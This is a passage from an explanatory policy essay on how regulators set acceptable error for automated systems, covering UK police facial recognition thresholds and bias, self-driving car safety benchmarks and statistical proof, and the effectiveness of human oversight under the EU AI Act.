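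The 56% and 14% figures come only from the NPCC documents and don't appear in the laboratory's published report or the Home Office's summary of it. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office does say that at the police setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches, which is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's figures.

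Leads fell much further in practice than the laboratory test would suggest. In the test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches, whereas the number of police searches that produced leads fell by three-quarters. One possible reason is that real pictures are worse than the laboratory's, which were in focus and showed the whole face, so true matches score lower. Another is that many of the lost leads were wrong. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, so each search has more chances of hitting a lookalike.

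At the higher threshold, 42 of every 100 searches stopped producing a lead, and no published figure shows how many of the lost leads were correct. If nearly all were wrong, the police lost almost nothing by using the higher threshold. Police could find out by taking old searches that ended in a confirmed identification and running them again at both settings. That study would be inexpensive and would give both sides better evidence.

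### How many false matches a lead is worth

Even with perfect figures of this kind, someone would still have to choose the threshold. Suppose police make 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not, and the laboratory's error rates apply. Each reduction in the threshold then produces more correct matches, but also more searches that return false ones.

| Change in threshold | Extra correct matches | Extra searches with a false match | False per extra correct match |
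|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 | 21 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 | 65 |

Almost anyone would accept the first change. The last would be hard to defend unless false matches did almost no harm. For the changes in between, someone who would accept ten false matches to identify one more suspect should stop at 0.80, and someone who would accept thirty should continue to 0.75.

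The figures in the last column also depend on how often the person is in the database. If the person were there in one search in five instead of one in two, every figure would be four times as high. This matters because the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, has urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and not to close any investigation before trying one (Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025)). This would solve some cases, but it would probably also add many searches for people whom police have never detained.

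### The case for the lower setting and the case against

Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. The Home Office says an operator and an investigator must both examine each potential match and look for corroboration, so no decision rests on the software alone. On this view, an officer loses only a few minutes checking a wrong face on a list, while leaving out the right one may mean a rapist is not identified. If that is right, a missed suspect is far worse than a false match, and a low threshold is sensible. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

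This argument depends on the quality of the checks. HMICFRS inspected them in 2026, at the Home Office's request, and published its findings in November. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Others uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

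The lack of reported wrongful arrests is also weak reassurance. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectors found police do not always log their searches. Someone who becomes a suspect through an unrecorded search will have trouble tracing the mistake. The article also cites an HMICFRS count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If the 74% is comparable with the earlier 56%, police now get leads from a larger share of searches than before the threshold changed.

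A false match can do harm without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says police detained him for 30 minutes after live face recognition cameras wrongly identified him. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match in the national database.

Civil liberties groups object to how these errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police kept rolling out a system they knew was biased. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Criticism also came from within policing, where two elected police and crime commissioners said in a statement from their association, the APCC, that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

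Their objection resembles HSE's reason for capping individual risk. A low threshold might do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to the people who receive most of the false matches. The police have a good general argument for tolerating some errors in a list of leads, but their argument for returning to this particular threshold is much weaker because they have not published how many correct leads the higher one lost.

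### Who receives the false matches

A false match puts people in the database at risk, because it points police towards one of them. It usually poses no risk to the unknown person in the picture. Police photographed the people in the database when they detained them, so some may never have been convicted of anything. HMICFRS found that forces had kept images they should have deleted.

Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The laboratory therefore estimated who would be falsely matched if the people in search pictures had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. White men made up about 69% of those arrests but 29% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of false top candidates, while Black women made up 1% of arrests and 9% of false top candidates. The estimate used a gallery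 with equal numbers from each group, so the shares of false candidates would differ in the real database.

The laboratory also pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can have a larger effect than the software's bias. If police searched for Black suspects more often, even an unbiased algorithm would produce more false matches among Black people, and a rule about the threshold could not correct that.

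### Chouldechova's identity

A legislator might try to avoid these arguments by requiring face recognition to be equally accurate for everyone. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, writing in 2017 about software that predicts reoffending, used a short formula to show why such a rule is incomplete:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For searches, the symbols have these meanings within any one group:

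- p is the base rate, the share of searches in which the person really is in the database.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of searches for people outside the database that return a match.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of searches for people in the database that miss them.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of matches that are correct.

The formula follows from counting matches, assuming that each search returns at most one candidate and that a search for someone in the database returns either that person or nobody. Correct matches make up p × (1 − FNR) of all searches, and false matches make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false to correct matches equals (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives the formula.

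Suppose police make 1,000 searches for each of two groups, and the software's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database | 500 | 200 |
| Person is not in the database | 500 | 800 |
| Correct matches | 450 | 180 |
| False matches | 50 | 80 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 90% | 69% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but 10% of matches are wrong for group A and 31% for group B. To make matches equally reliable while still finding 180 people in group B, the software could raise only 20 false matches there. Its false positive rate would then be 2.5% for group B and 10% for group A. An engineer can equalise either the false positive rate or the reliability of matches, but can't equalise both along with the share of people found unless the base rates are equal or the software makes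 no false matches.

A standard that requires equal accuracy must therefore specify the measure of accuracy, and people have reasons to want different measures. An officer deciding whether to visit a candidate needs matches to be equally reliable. A law-abiding person in the database would prefer equal false positive rates. Victims of crime have an interest in equal false negative rates, since a missed suspect may be the person who attacked them.

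Chouldechova's identity does not justify the gaps in the British test. Differences in base rates cannot have caused those gaps, because the laboratory measured false positives only in searches for people who were not in the gallery. Better software can also greatly reduce the conflict. With a false negative rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, matches in the example would be correct 99.9% of the time for group A and 99.6% for group B. Police were using a 2020 version of the Cognitec software, although the company had since updated it several times, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out.

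A standard based on false positives also has to specify how to compare their rates between groups. In the laboratory's test, the false positive rate for Black subjects was about four times that for white subjects at 0.70, and well over a hundred times at 0.80. Limiting this ratio would favour 0.70, even though half of all searches for Black people outside the gallery produced a false match at that threshold. If the standard instead limited the difference between the rates, it would favour 0.80, because the gap fell from 39 percentage points at 0.70 to about 5.

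### What the courts and the government require

The leading British judgment is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, in which Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live face recognition cameras. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's wish to keep details secret as an excuse for this failure.

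The judges required an investigation and clearer rules, but they did not find that the software was biased or set a figure for unacceptable bias. The equality duty also covers retrospective searches, and the laboratory's test is the kind of investigation the court had in mind. But the duty is to have due regard to equality, so police who discover a gap must take it seriously but do not necessarily have to close it.

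Police forces have discretion over their match thresholds. For live cameras, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64 and Essex Police uses 55, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales officers need "a full rationale" to set a lower threshold, but no force needs a judge's permission. A national rule fixing the threshold at 0.64 would achieve little, because new software could change what that score means. The rule would have to limit error rates instead, measured on images and databases like those police use.

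The government announced a new law on 4 November 2026. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), independent testers will have to check police technology for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog will be able to seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules. Another rule would allow face recognition only in areas where officers believe wanted people could be present, which fits live cameras better than database searches. Liberty had asked in the consultation for the law to cover both.

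The Home Office also promised forces a replacement algorithm from 2027, a year later than it had expected, and called it "without bias". It had earlier said, more carefully, that police could use the new algorithm at settings with "no significant demographic variation". Statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the gap. The old software met the same condition for false positives at 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white subjects, because 401 volunteers were too few to rule out chance, but the gap might have been significant in a larger test.

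A maximum false positive rate for every group would avoid rewarding small tests, but somebody would have to choose the maximum. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plans and listed what they left out, including who will determine the "acceptability of individual technological applications" (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)).

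## Self-driving cars: safety measured against a human driver

Legislators can avoid choosing a figure for acceptable error by requiring a machine to do at least as well as a person. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes this approach with self-driving cars, aiming for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". Comparing diagnostic software with doctors did not settle the threshold, because doctors vary. Drivers vary too, but police and insurers have recorded their crashes for decades, so the comparison should be easier.

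### The British standard

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle drives itself "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". The EU's AI Act similarly requires residual risk to be "acceptable" and leaves providers to interpret the word. The UK Parliament instead required the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles after consulting businesses, road users and road safety groups. Both Houses must approve the first statement before the secretary can authorise any self-driving vehicle.

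The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. If self-driving cars crashed 10% less per mile than the people they replaced, but were so convenient that people travelled 20% further, the number of crashes would rise by 8%.

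The Department for Transport published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the required level of safety as "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, that international rules use the same standard as the draft, and that requiring more would delay cars that might save lives.

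When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. The argument about delay is reasonable if cars that just meet the standard are safer than the driving they replace. The department expects them to be, because human drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But a stricter standard might lead to more deaths now and save more lives later, and crash statistics can't determine how to weigh one against the other.

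The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour. A self-driving car should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and respond to instructions from the emergency services. The department assumes, plausibly, that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. However, a car could pass every behavioural test and still have a rare fault that kills someone.

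Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined because early British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late, after the secretary has authorised the car. More driving and better records would reduce these measurement problems. The department also mentioned the difficulty of setting a target high enough to matter without keeping useful cars off the road, which better data would not solve.

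### Which driver, on which roads

Regulators and their advisers have proposed quite different people, and two computer models, as the driver to beat.

| Benchmark driver | Who proposed or uses it |
|---|---|
| The average driver | Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, as one of three options |
| A driver who never causes an accident through their own fault | Law Commissions, as another option |
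| An unimpaired, undistracted driver who follows traffic rules | The draft British statement |
| A driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner | RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority |
| Two mathematical models of a braking driver | UN rules on lane keeping |

The choice of human driver for comparison affects which self-driving cars pass. Suppose drivers in a city have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and that impaired, distracted or law-breaking drivers cover a fifth of those miles but have half the crashes. The remaining drivers then have 50 crashes in 80 million miles, or 62.5 per 100 million. A self-driving car with 80 injury crashes per 100 million miles would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

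That calculation requires the number of miles that sober, attentive people drive. Police can often establish whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records this mileage, so analysts must estimate it. Their estimate determines how strict the benchmark is.

The draft statement also asks for human data from "comparable locations and circumstances", since a car that drives only on motorways should not get credit for avoiding the dangers of city streets. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, made a similar request about EU rules, warning that decades-old national averages for several types of vehicle would be a poor guide to the safety of automated valet parking. It also wanted the required safety level set above current performance, because the EU has promised to make its roads safer. If Britain meets its target of cutting road deaths and serious injuries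 by 65% by 2035, a benchmark based on today's drivers will look lax within ten years.

### Numbers for keeping in lane

International rules have used the careful driver for longer, and in one narrow area they add numbers. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". It also contains values that an engineer can test on a track:

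- At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front.
- At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less.
- In an ordinary lane change, it must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3.0 m/s², unless local traffic rules are more specific.

Another rule covers a slower vehicle that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed v, is longer than

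v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

A car closing on another vehicle at v m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to lose its extra speed. Dividing that distance by v gives the formula's first term, v/(2 × 6) seconds, and the second term adds 0.35 seconds for reacting. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the formula gives about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the gap is larger than that and the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, a collision means the system has failed.

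These rules are further evidence against the strong claim, but they also involve choices about who should bear a risk. When a system has a serious fault, or its driver ignores a request to take over, the car may change lanes to stop somewhere safer. The regulation then raises the limit on how hard the lane change may make other drivers brake, from 3.0 to 3.7 m/s². The limit is a physical quantity, but the drafters set it by deciding how much braking other drivers should have to accept for the sake of a car in trouble.

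The regulation uses a human benchmark to determine which other crashes a system should have avoided, and offers two driver models as guidance. In the first, the simulated driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then brakes hard 1.15 seconds later, but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the second, the driver brakes earlier and more gently, in proportion to the danger.

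*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had filmed volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, another vehicle had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three events. The second braked much earlier than the volunteers, and the researchers thought it might be overreacting to small sideways movements.

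The selection of events favoured the volunteers, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that the driver avoided. Three crashes therefore don't prove that the first model is worse than ordinary people overall. The late braking is more worrying, because a manufacturer could use that model to classify a crash as unpreventable when an ordinary volunteer had prevented it. Olleja and colleagues noted that the regulation gives no source or reasons for the first model's settings. Better validation would show how closely a model matches particular drivers, but someone would still have to decide which drivers count as competent and careful.

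The regulation is not entirely consistent on that point. An annex requires manufacturers to show that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, overall or in any relevant type of situation. This passage omits the words "competently and carefully", so a manufacturer could read it as a comparison with average traffic.

### A reasoned case in place of a number

Lane keeping on a motorway involves few kinds of danger, so a committee can list them and assign values to them. City driving involves far more, from cyclists to burst water mains. The new UN rules on automated driving cover vehicles that perform the whole driving task. They rely mainly on a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

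For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car will hit cyclists at junctions no more often than a careful driver would, because it detects them early enough and gives way to them. The evidence could include simulations, track tests and supervised driving on real streets. The manufacturer must also define the conditions in which the car will operate, have auditors check how it manages safety, and monitor the cars after sale. The authority reviews the case and can demand more tests.

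The UN's vehicle standards forum approved two versions of the rules in June 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, which recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. The rules were expected to take effect in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the binding version is taking longer. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to it, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026). It will come into force at the end of that period, in early 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

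Both versions require a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's summary of the January draft, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the vehicle must also perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Some requirements are worded as absolutes, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". But the draft sets no "objective and quantitative performance requirements", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative also said at a UN session in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the safety case and monitoring, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records.

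Manufacturers therefore have to work out what the benchmark means for their own vehicles. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, and explain their choice. It does not favour any of these approaches. Two manufacturers could so measure similar cars against different drivers, much as the two providers of hiring tools chose different measures of fairness.

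But the car maker faces a stricter check than those providers in countries that approve vehicles before sale, because an authority reviews the safety case and can reject a weak comparison. More specific rules could also develop from individual cases, as they have for some medical devices. China has already told the UN forum that its national rules will build on the global text and add more detailed provisions.

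This approach is harder to adopt in the United States, where the law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. As of March 2026, it had no federal safety standard for automated driving, so the legal preference for measurable requirements had not been enough to produce one.

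### Fewer deaths, but different victims

A fleet of self-driving cars can be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous for some people. The figures below are invented for a city where everyone travels as far as they did before the fleet arrived.

| Deaths in a year | Human drivers | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

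The cars satisfy the British Act's aim of making roads safer overall, but they may not satisfy the draft principles. In the consultation paper, the department wrote that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group of road users, which would rule these cars out. Under the weaker wording of the principle itself, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". A manufacturer could argue that ten more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are proportionate to 40 fewer among people in cars. Pedestrians could reply that they gain nothing from the ride and never agreed to the exchange.

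The lane-keeping regulation also limits such offsets, by requiring no increase in risk in each relevant type of situation. A manufacturer can't use fewer rear-end crashes to excuse more crashes with vehicles that cut in. But the regulation refers to the overall risk to drivers, passengers and other road users, so it's uncertain whether a gain for one group could cancel a loss for another in the same situation.

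New kinds of accident create a similar difficulty. Suppose a fleet prevents 40 deaths a year that drunk or tired drivers would have caused, but kills five people because its software fails to recognise someone lying in the road. The fleet saves far more people than it kills, but it fails the behavioural principles because any attentive driver would have stopped. The 40 people it saves have as strong a claim to protection as the five it kills, although nobody can identify them. The families of the five can still reasonably complain that the car fell short of the standard of driving set in law.

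Engineers may be able to correct the fault and update every car, which no regulator can do with human drivers. Until they do, an authority must decide whether to keep the fleet on the road. The department accepts that self-driving cars may introduce different risks and that zero collisions would be unrealistic, but it has not stated how many deaths from those different risks would be too many.

### The distance needed for proof

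Even if everybody agreed on which driver, roads and victims to use in the comparison, a manufacturer would struggle to prove that its car met the standard for deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet may have none by luck.

If deaths occur independently at a rate of R per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−Rn). To be confident to a level C that the true rate is below R, the manufacturer needs that chance to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

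n = −ln(1 − C) / R.

American drivers in the mid-2010s had a rate of roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this would take about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 / 0.0000000109). A thousand cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need seven and a half years to cover that distance.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers could fail this test, because it would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the manufacturer would need about 435 million miles in total to show the same thing, and after two, about 578 million.

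A stricter benchmark increases the distance that the cars must drive without a death. If careful and competent drivers have half the average death rate, that distance doubles from 275 million to 550 million miles. Accepting 80% confidence instead of 95% would reduce the original 275 million to 148 million, but accepting a greater chance of approving a dangerous car is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described.

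A regulator can set a precise limit on the rate of fatal crashes and still have no way to verify, before release, that a self-driving car meets it. The trial of IDx-DR, the eye-disease software, did not face this difficulty, because missed cases were common enough to measure in a single trial. The verification problem would remain even if everybody agreed on values, so it is separate from the weak claim.

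Manufacturers have several partial solutions. They can simulate billions of miles, but the results depend on how accurate the simulation is, and the lane-keeping regulation does not let simulation replace its physical tests. They can count minor crashes, which are common enough to measure, but a car that rarely has minor crashes could still have a fault that kills at high speed. They can also release a few cars and add more as the evidence grows. The British scheme is closest to this last approach, since the transport secretary must report every year on whether the fleet meets the Act's two aims. Gradual release is probably the most practical option, but it exposes other road users to cars whose safety is still being tested.

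Software updates complicate any of these methods. If a manufacturer changes how the car drives after 200 million miles, it has to argue that those miles are still evidence of the car's safety. It would be unreasonable to restart the count after every update, but including all the earlier miles would overstate the car's safety if the update introduced a new fault.

### What driverless fleets have shown

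The best evidence cited in the British consultation comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. Waymo's peer-reviewed research found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The company also reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists.

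A separate study compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those of the overall driving population. Property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. The two studies support each other to some extent because they measure harm differently. Police records miss some human crashes, which can make human drivers look safer than they are, whereas insurers have their own reasons to record every claim. But Waymo conducted the first study and supplied data for the second, so neither is fully independent.

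The benchmark is also disputed. The department concluded from these results that current driverless cars perform better than an "average human driver", but the Act sets a different standard. The department noted evidence that one operator also compares its system with an ideal driver who never gets tired or distracted, which might be closer to the Act's standard.

The size of the reduction weakens this objection. A fleet with 85% fewer serious crashes than average has 15% of the average rate, so it would do worse than careful and competent drivers only if their rate was even lower. If their rate was half the average, Waymo's cars would still have 70% fewer serious crashes than those drivers. Assuming the 85% figure is about right, the result would reverse only if careless or impaired driving accounted for nearly all serious crashes. The figure is somewhat uncertain because serious crashes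 are rare.

The figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that in these cities Waymo has not made its passengers safer by endangering people outside the car. But they don't rule out new kinds of accident, because a large fall in familiar crashes could hide a few unfamiliar ones.

56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering it without a death. Even zero deaths over that distance would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the cars' death rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. Waymo's cars have kept driving since January 2025, so this gap is narrowing, but to close it they would need to drive almost five times the original 56.7 million miles without a death.

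The results also come from one company, on roads it chose. As the department acknowledged, other operators may do worse, and Waymo may do worse in Britain, where the roads and other drivers are different. Britain has no large driverless fleet yet. A new manufacturer applying there could show how its car behaves in tests and simulations, but would have few or no driverless miles on British roads for comparison.

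## Human oversight of decisions about people

A self-driving car has to match a careful human driver, but in hiring, lending and welfare, legislators have made people responsible for checking AI systems. A recruiter, loan officer or caseworker reviews what the system recommends and is supposed to catch its mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires this oversight to be effective and "commensurate" with the risks, so somebody has to decide how much oversight is enough.

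Reviewers are also left with questions that the law and its standards don't settle, because Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A recruiter who can override an AI system's shortlist may therefore be the person who decides how unequal it can be.

### Features, staffing and outcomes

Features are the easiest part of oversight to specify. Under Article 14, the provider must supply a system that lets overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. An engineer can build all of this, and an auditor can quickly check that it works. But an override doesn't help loan applicants if the loan officer never uses it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes Article 14 as a capability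 standard, because a person must be able to override the system, and argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can.

A specification can also cover staffing. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A standard could express these requirements as numbers, such as hours of training or a maximum number of cases a day. A caseworker who reviews 120 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. Researchers could measure how many more errors the caseworker would catch with eight minutes per claim, but doubling the time would require twice as many staff, and somebody has to decide whether catching those errors is worth the cost.

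For recruitment, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions about features and staffing, such as whether more than one person reviews each case, whether the interface offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction, and how overseers learn to interpret the system's explanations. These questions are sensible, but a company could answer them all without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors.

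The remaining option is to specify outcomes, for instance that reviewers must catch at least half of the system's wrong recommendations. This comes closest to the purpose of oversight but is the hardest to check, because an auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong. The share of errors caught is also not enough by itself, since a reviewer who overturned every recommendation would catch all the errors but also reject all the correct recommendations.

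### When review adds errors

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong at a rate e. A reviewer overturns a share d of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones. After review, the errors consist of the wrong recommendations that the reviewer let through, e(1 − d), and the right ones that the reviewer spoiled, f(1 − e). Review therefore reduces the number of errors only when

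d·e > f·(1 − e).

In 1,000 cases with e = 5%, d = 30% and f = 4%, the system makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 15 of them but also overturns 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 73.

This reviewer is over seven times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. To correct as many as they introduce, they would have to catch 76% of the errors or overturn no more than about 1.6% of the right recommendations.

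The same reviewer would reduce errors in a less accurate system. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, the reviewer would correct 60 errors and add 32, reducing the total from 200 to 172. The reviewer reduces total errors only when the system's error rate is above about 12%. A standard that fixed d and f for every system would therefore be unsuitable for some of them, and a provider that improves its system may have to change the oversight as well.

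Counting all errors equally is a choice. Suppose the 1,000 cases are applications for a welfare benefit, and the system recommends refusing 240 of them, 40 wrongly. The reviewer sympathises with applicants and overturns most of these recommendations. The figures are invented, but the totals match those above.

| | System alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 40 | 28 |
| Wrongful approvals | 10 | 45 |
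| Total errors | 50 | 73 |
| Harm if both errors count equally | 50 | 73 |
| Harm if a wrongful refusal counts five times | 210 | 185 |

The caseworker's review prevents 12 wrongful refusals but adds 35 wrongful approvals. It does more good than harm if refusing someone who is entitled to the benefit is at least three times as bad as paying someone who isn't. A finance ministry and a charity for homeless people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the caseworker should be able to override the system.

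If human review increased both false positives and false negatives, no weighting of the two could justify it as a way of preventing mistakes. There might still be other reasons to involve a person. For example, an applicant can explain a gap in her CV to a recruiter and hold the recruiter responsible for ignoring the explanation. Those reasons would support human contact, but not necessarily review by someone who processes 120 files a day and never meets the applicants.

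### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 contains one number, a staffing requirement that at least two competent people separately confirm a biometric match. Suppose each reviewer confirms 10 of every 100 false matches and 95 of every 100 true ones. If reviewers err independently, adding reviewers has these effects.

| People who must confirm | False matches confirmed, of 100 | True matches confirmed, of 100 |
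|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95 |
| 2 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 86 |

Adding a second reviewer eliminates nine false matches and loses five true ones. Almost anyone would accept that trade-off if a false match could lead to an arrest. A third reviewer would eliminate about one more false match and lose four more true ones, which is harder to justify. Legislators who require two confirmations have in effect decided roughly how many true matches they would lose to avoid a wrongful identification, although the Act contains no such calculation.

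The benefit depends heavily on the reviewers working "separately". If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with half of the mistakes, five false matches in 100 get through instead of one. The two checks that British police make are not separate in this sense, because the investigator sees only matches that the operator has passed on. Two people looking at the same blurred picture may also make the same mistake without speaking to each other. The rule sets the number of reviewers and requires them to be competent, but an organisation has to test its reviewers to find out how much protection they provide.

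### What experiments on reviewers have found

Researchers have doubted for decades that people are good at overseeing automated systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study in which Skitka and colleagues showed that people with an automated flying aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on machines "automation bias".

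Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) applied such findings to the law. Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them. Green also argued that the promise of oversight could make a faulty algorithm look legitimate, and wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued for using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

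The most relevant large experiment on hiring and lending comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, as described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as job applicants, and as borrowers they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

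The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced measured accuracy from about 92% to about 85%. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers gave 460 participants no AI, 474 a fair model and 477 a generic one. They warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid everyone according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

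Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but their nationality bias remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so their review did not filter out the discrimination.

Even when the machine graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attributed their choices to algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a machine too little, rather than automation bias. Reviewers can apparently reject much of a system's good advice and still be influenced by its discriminatory bias.

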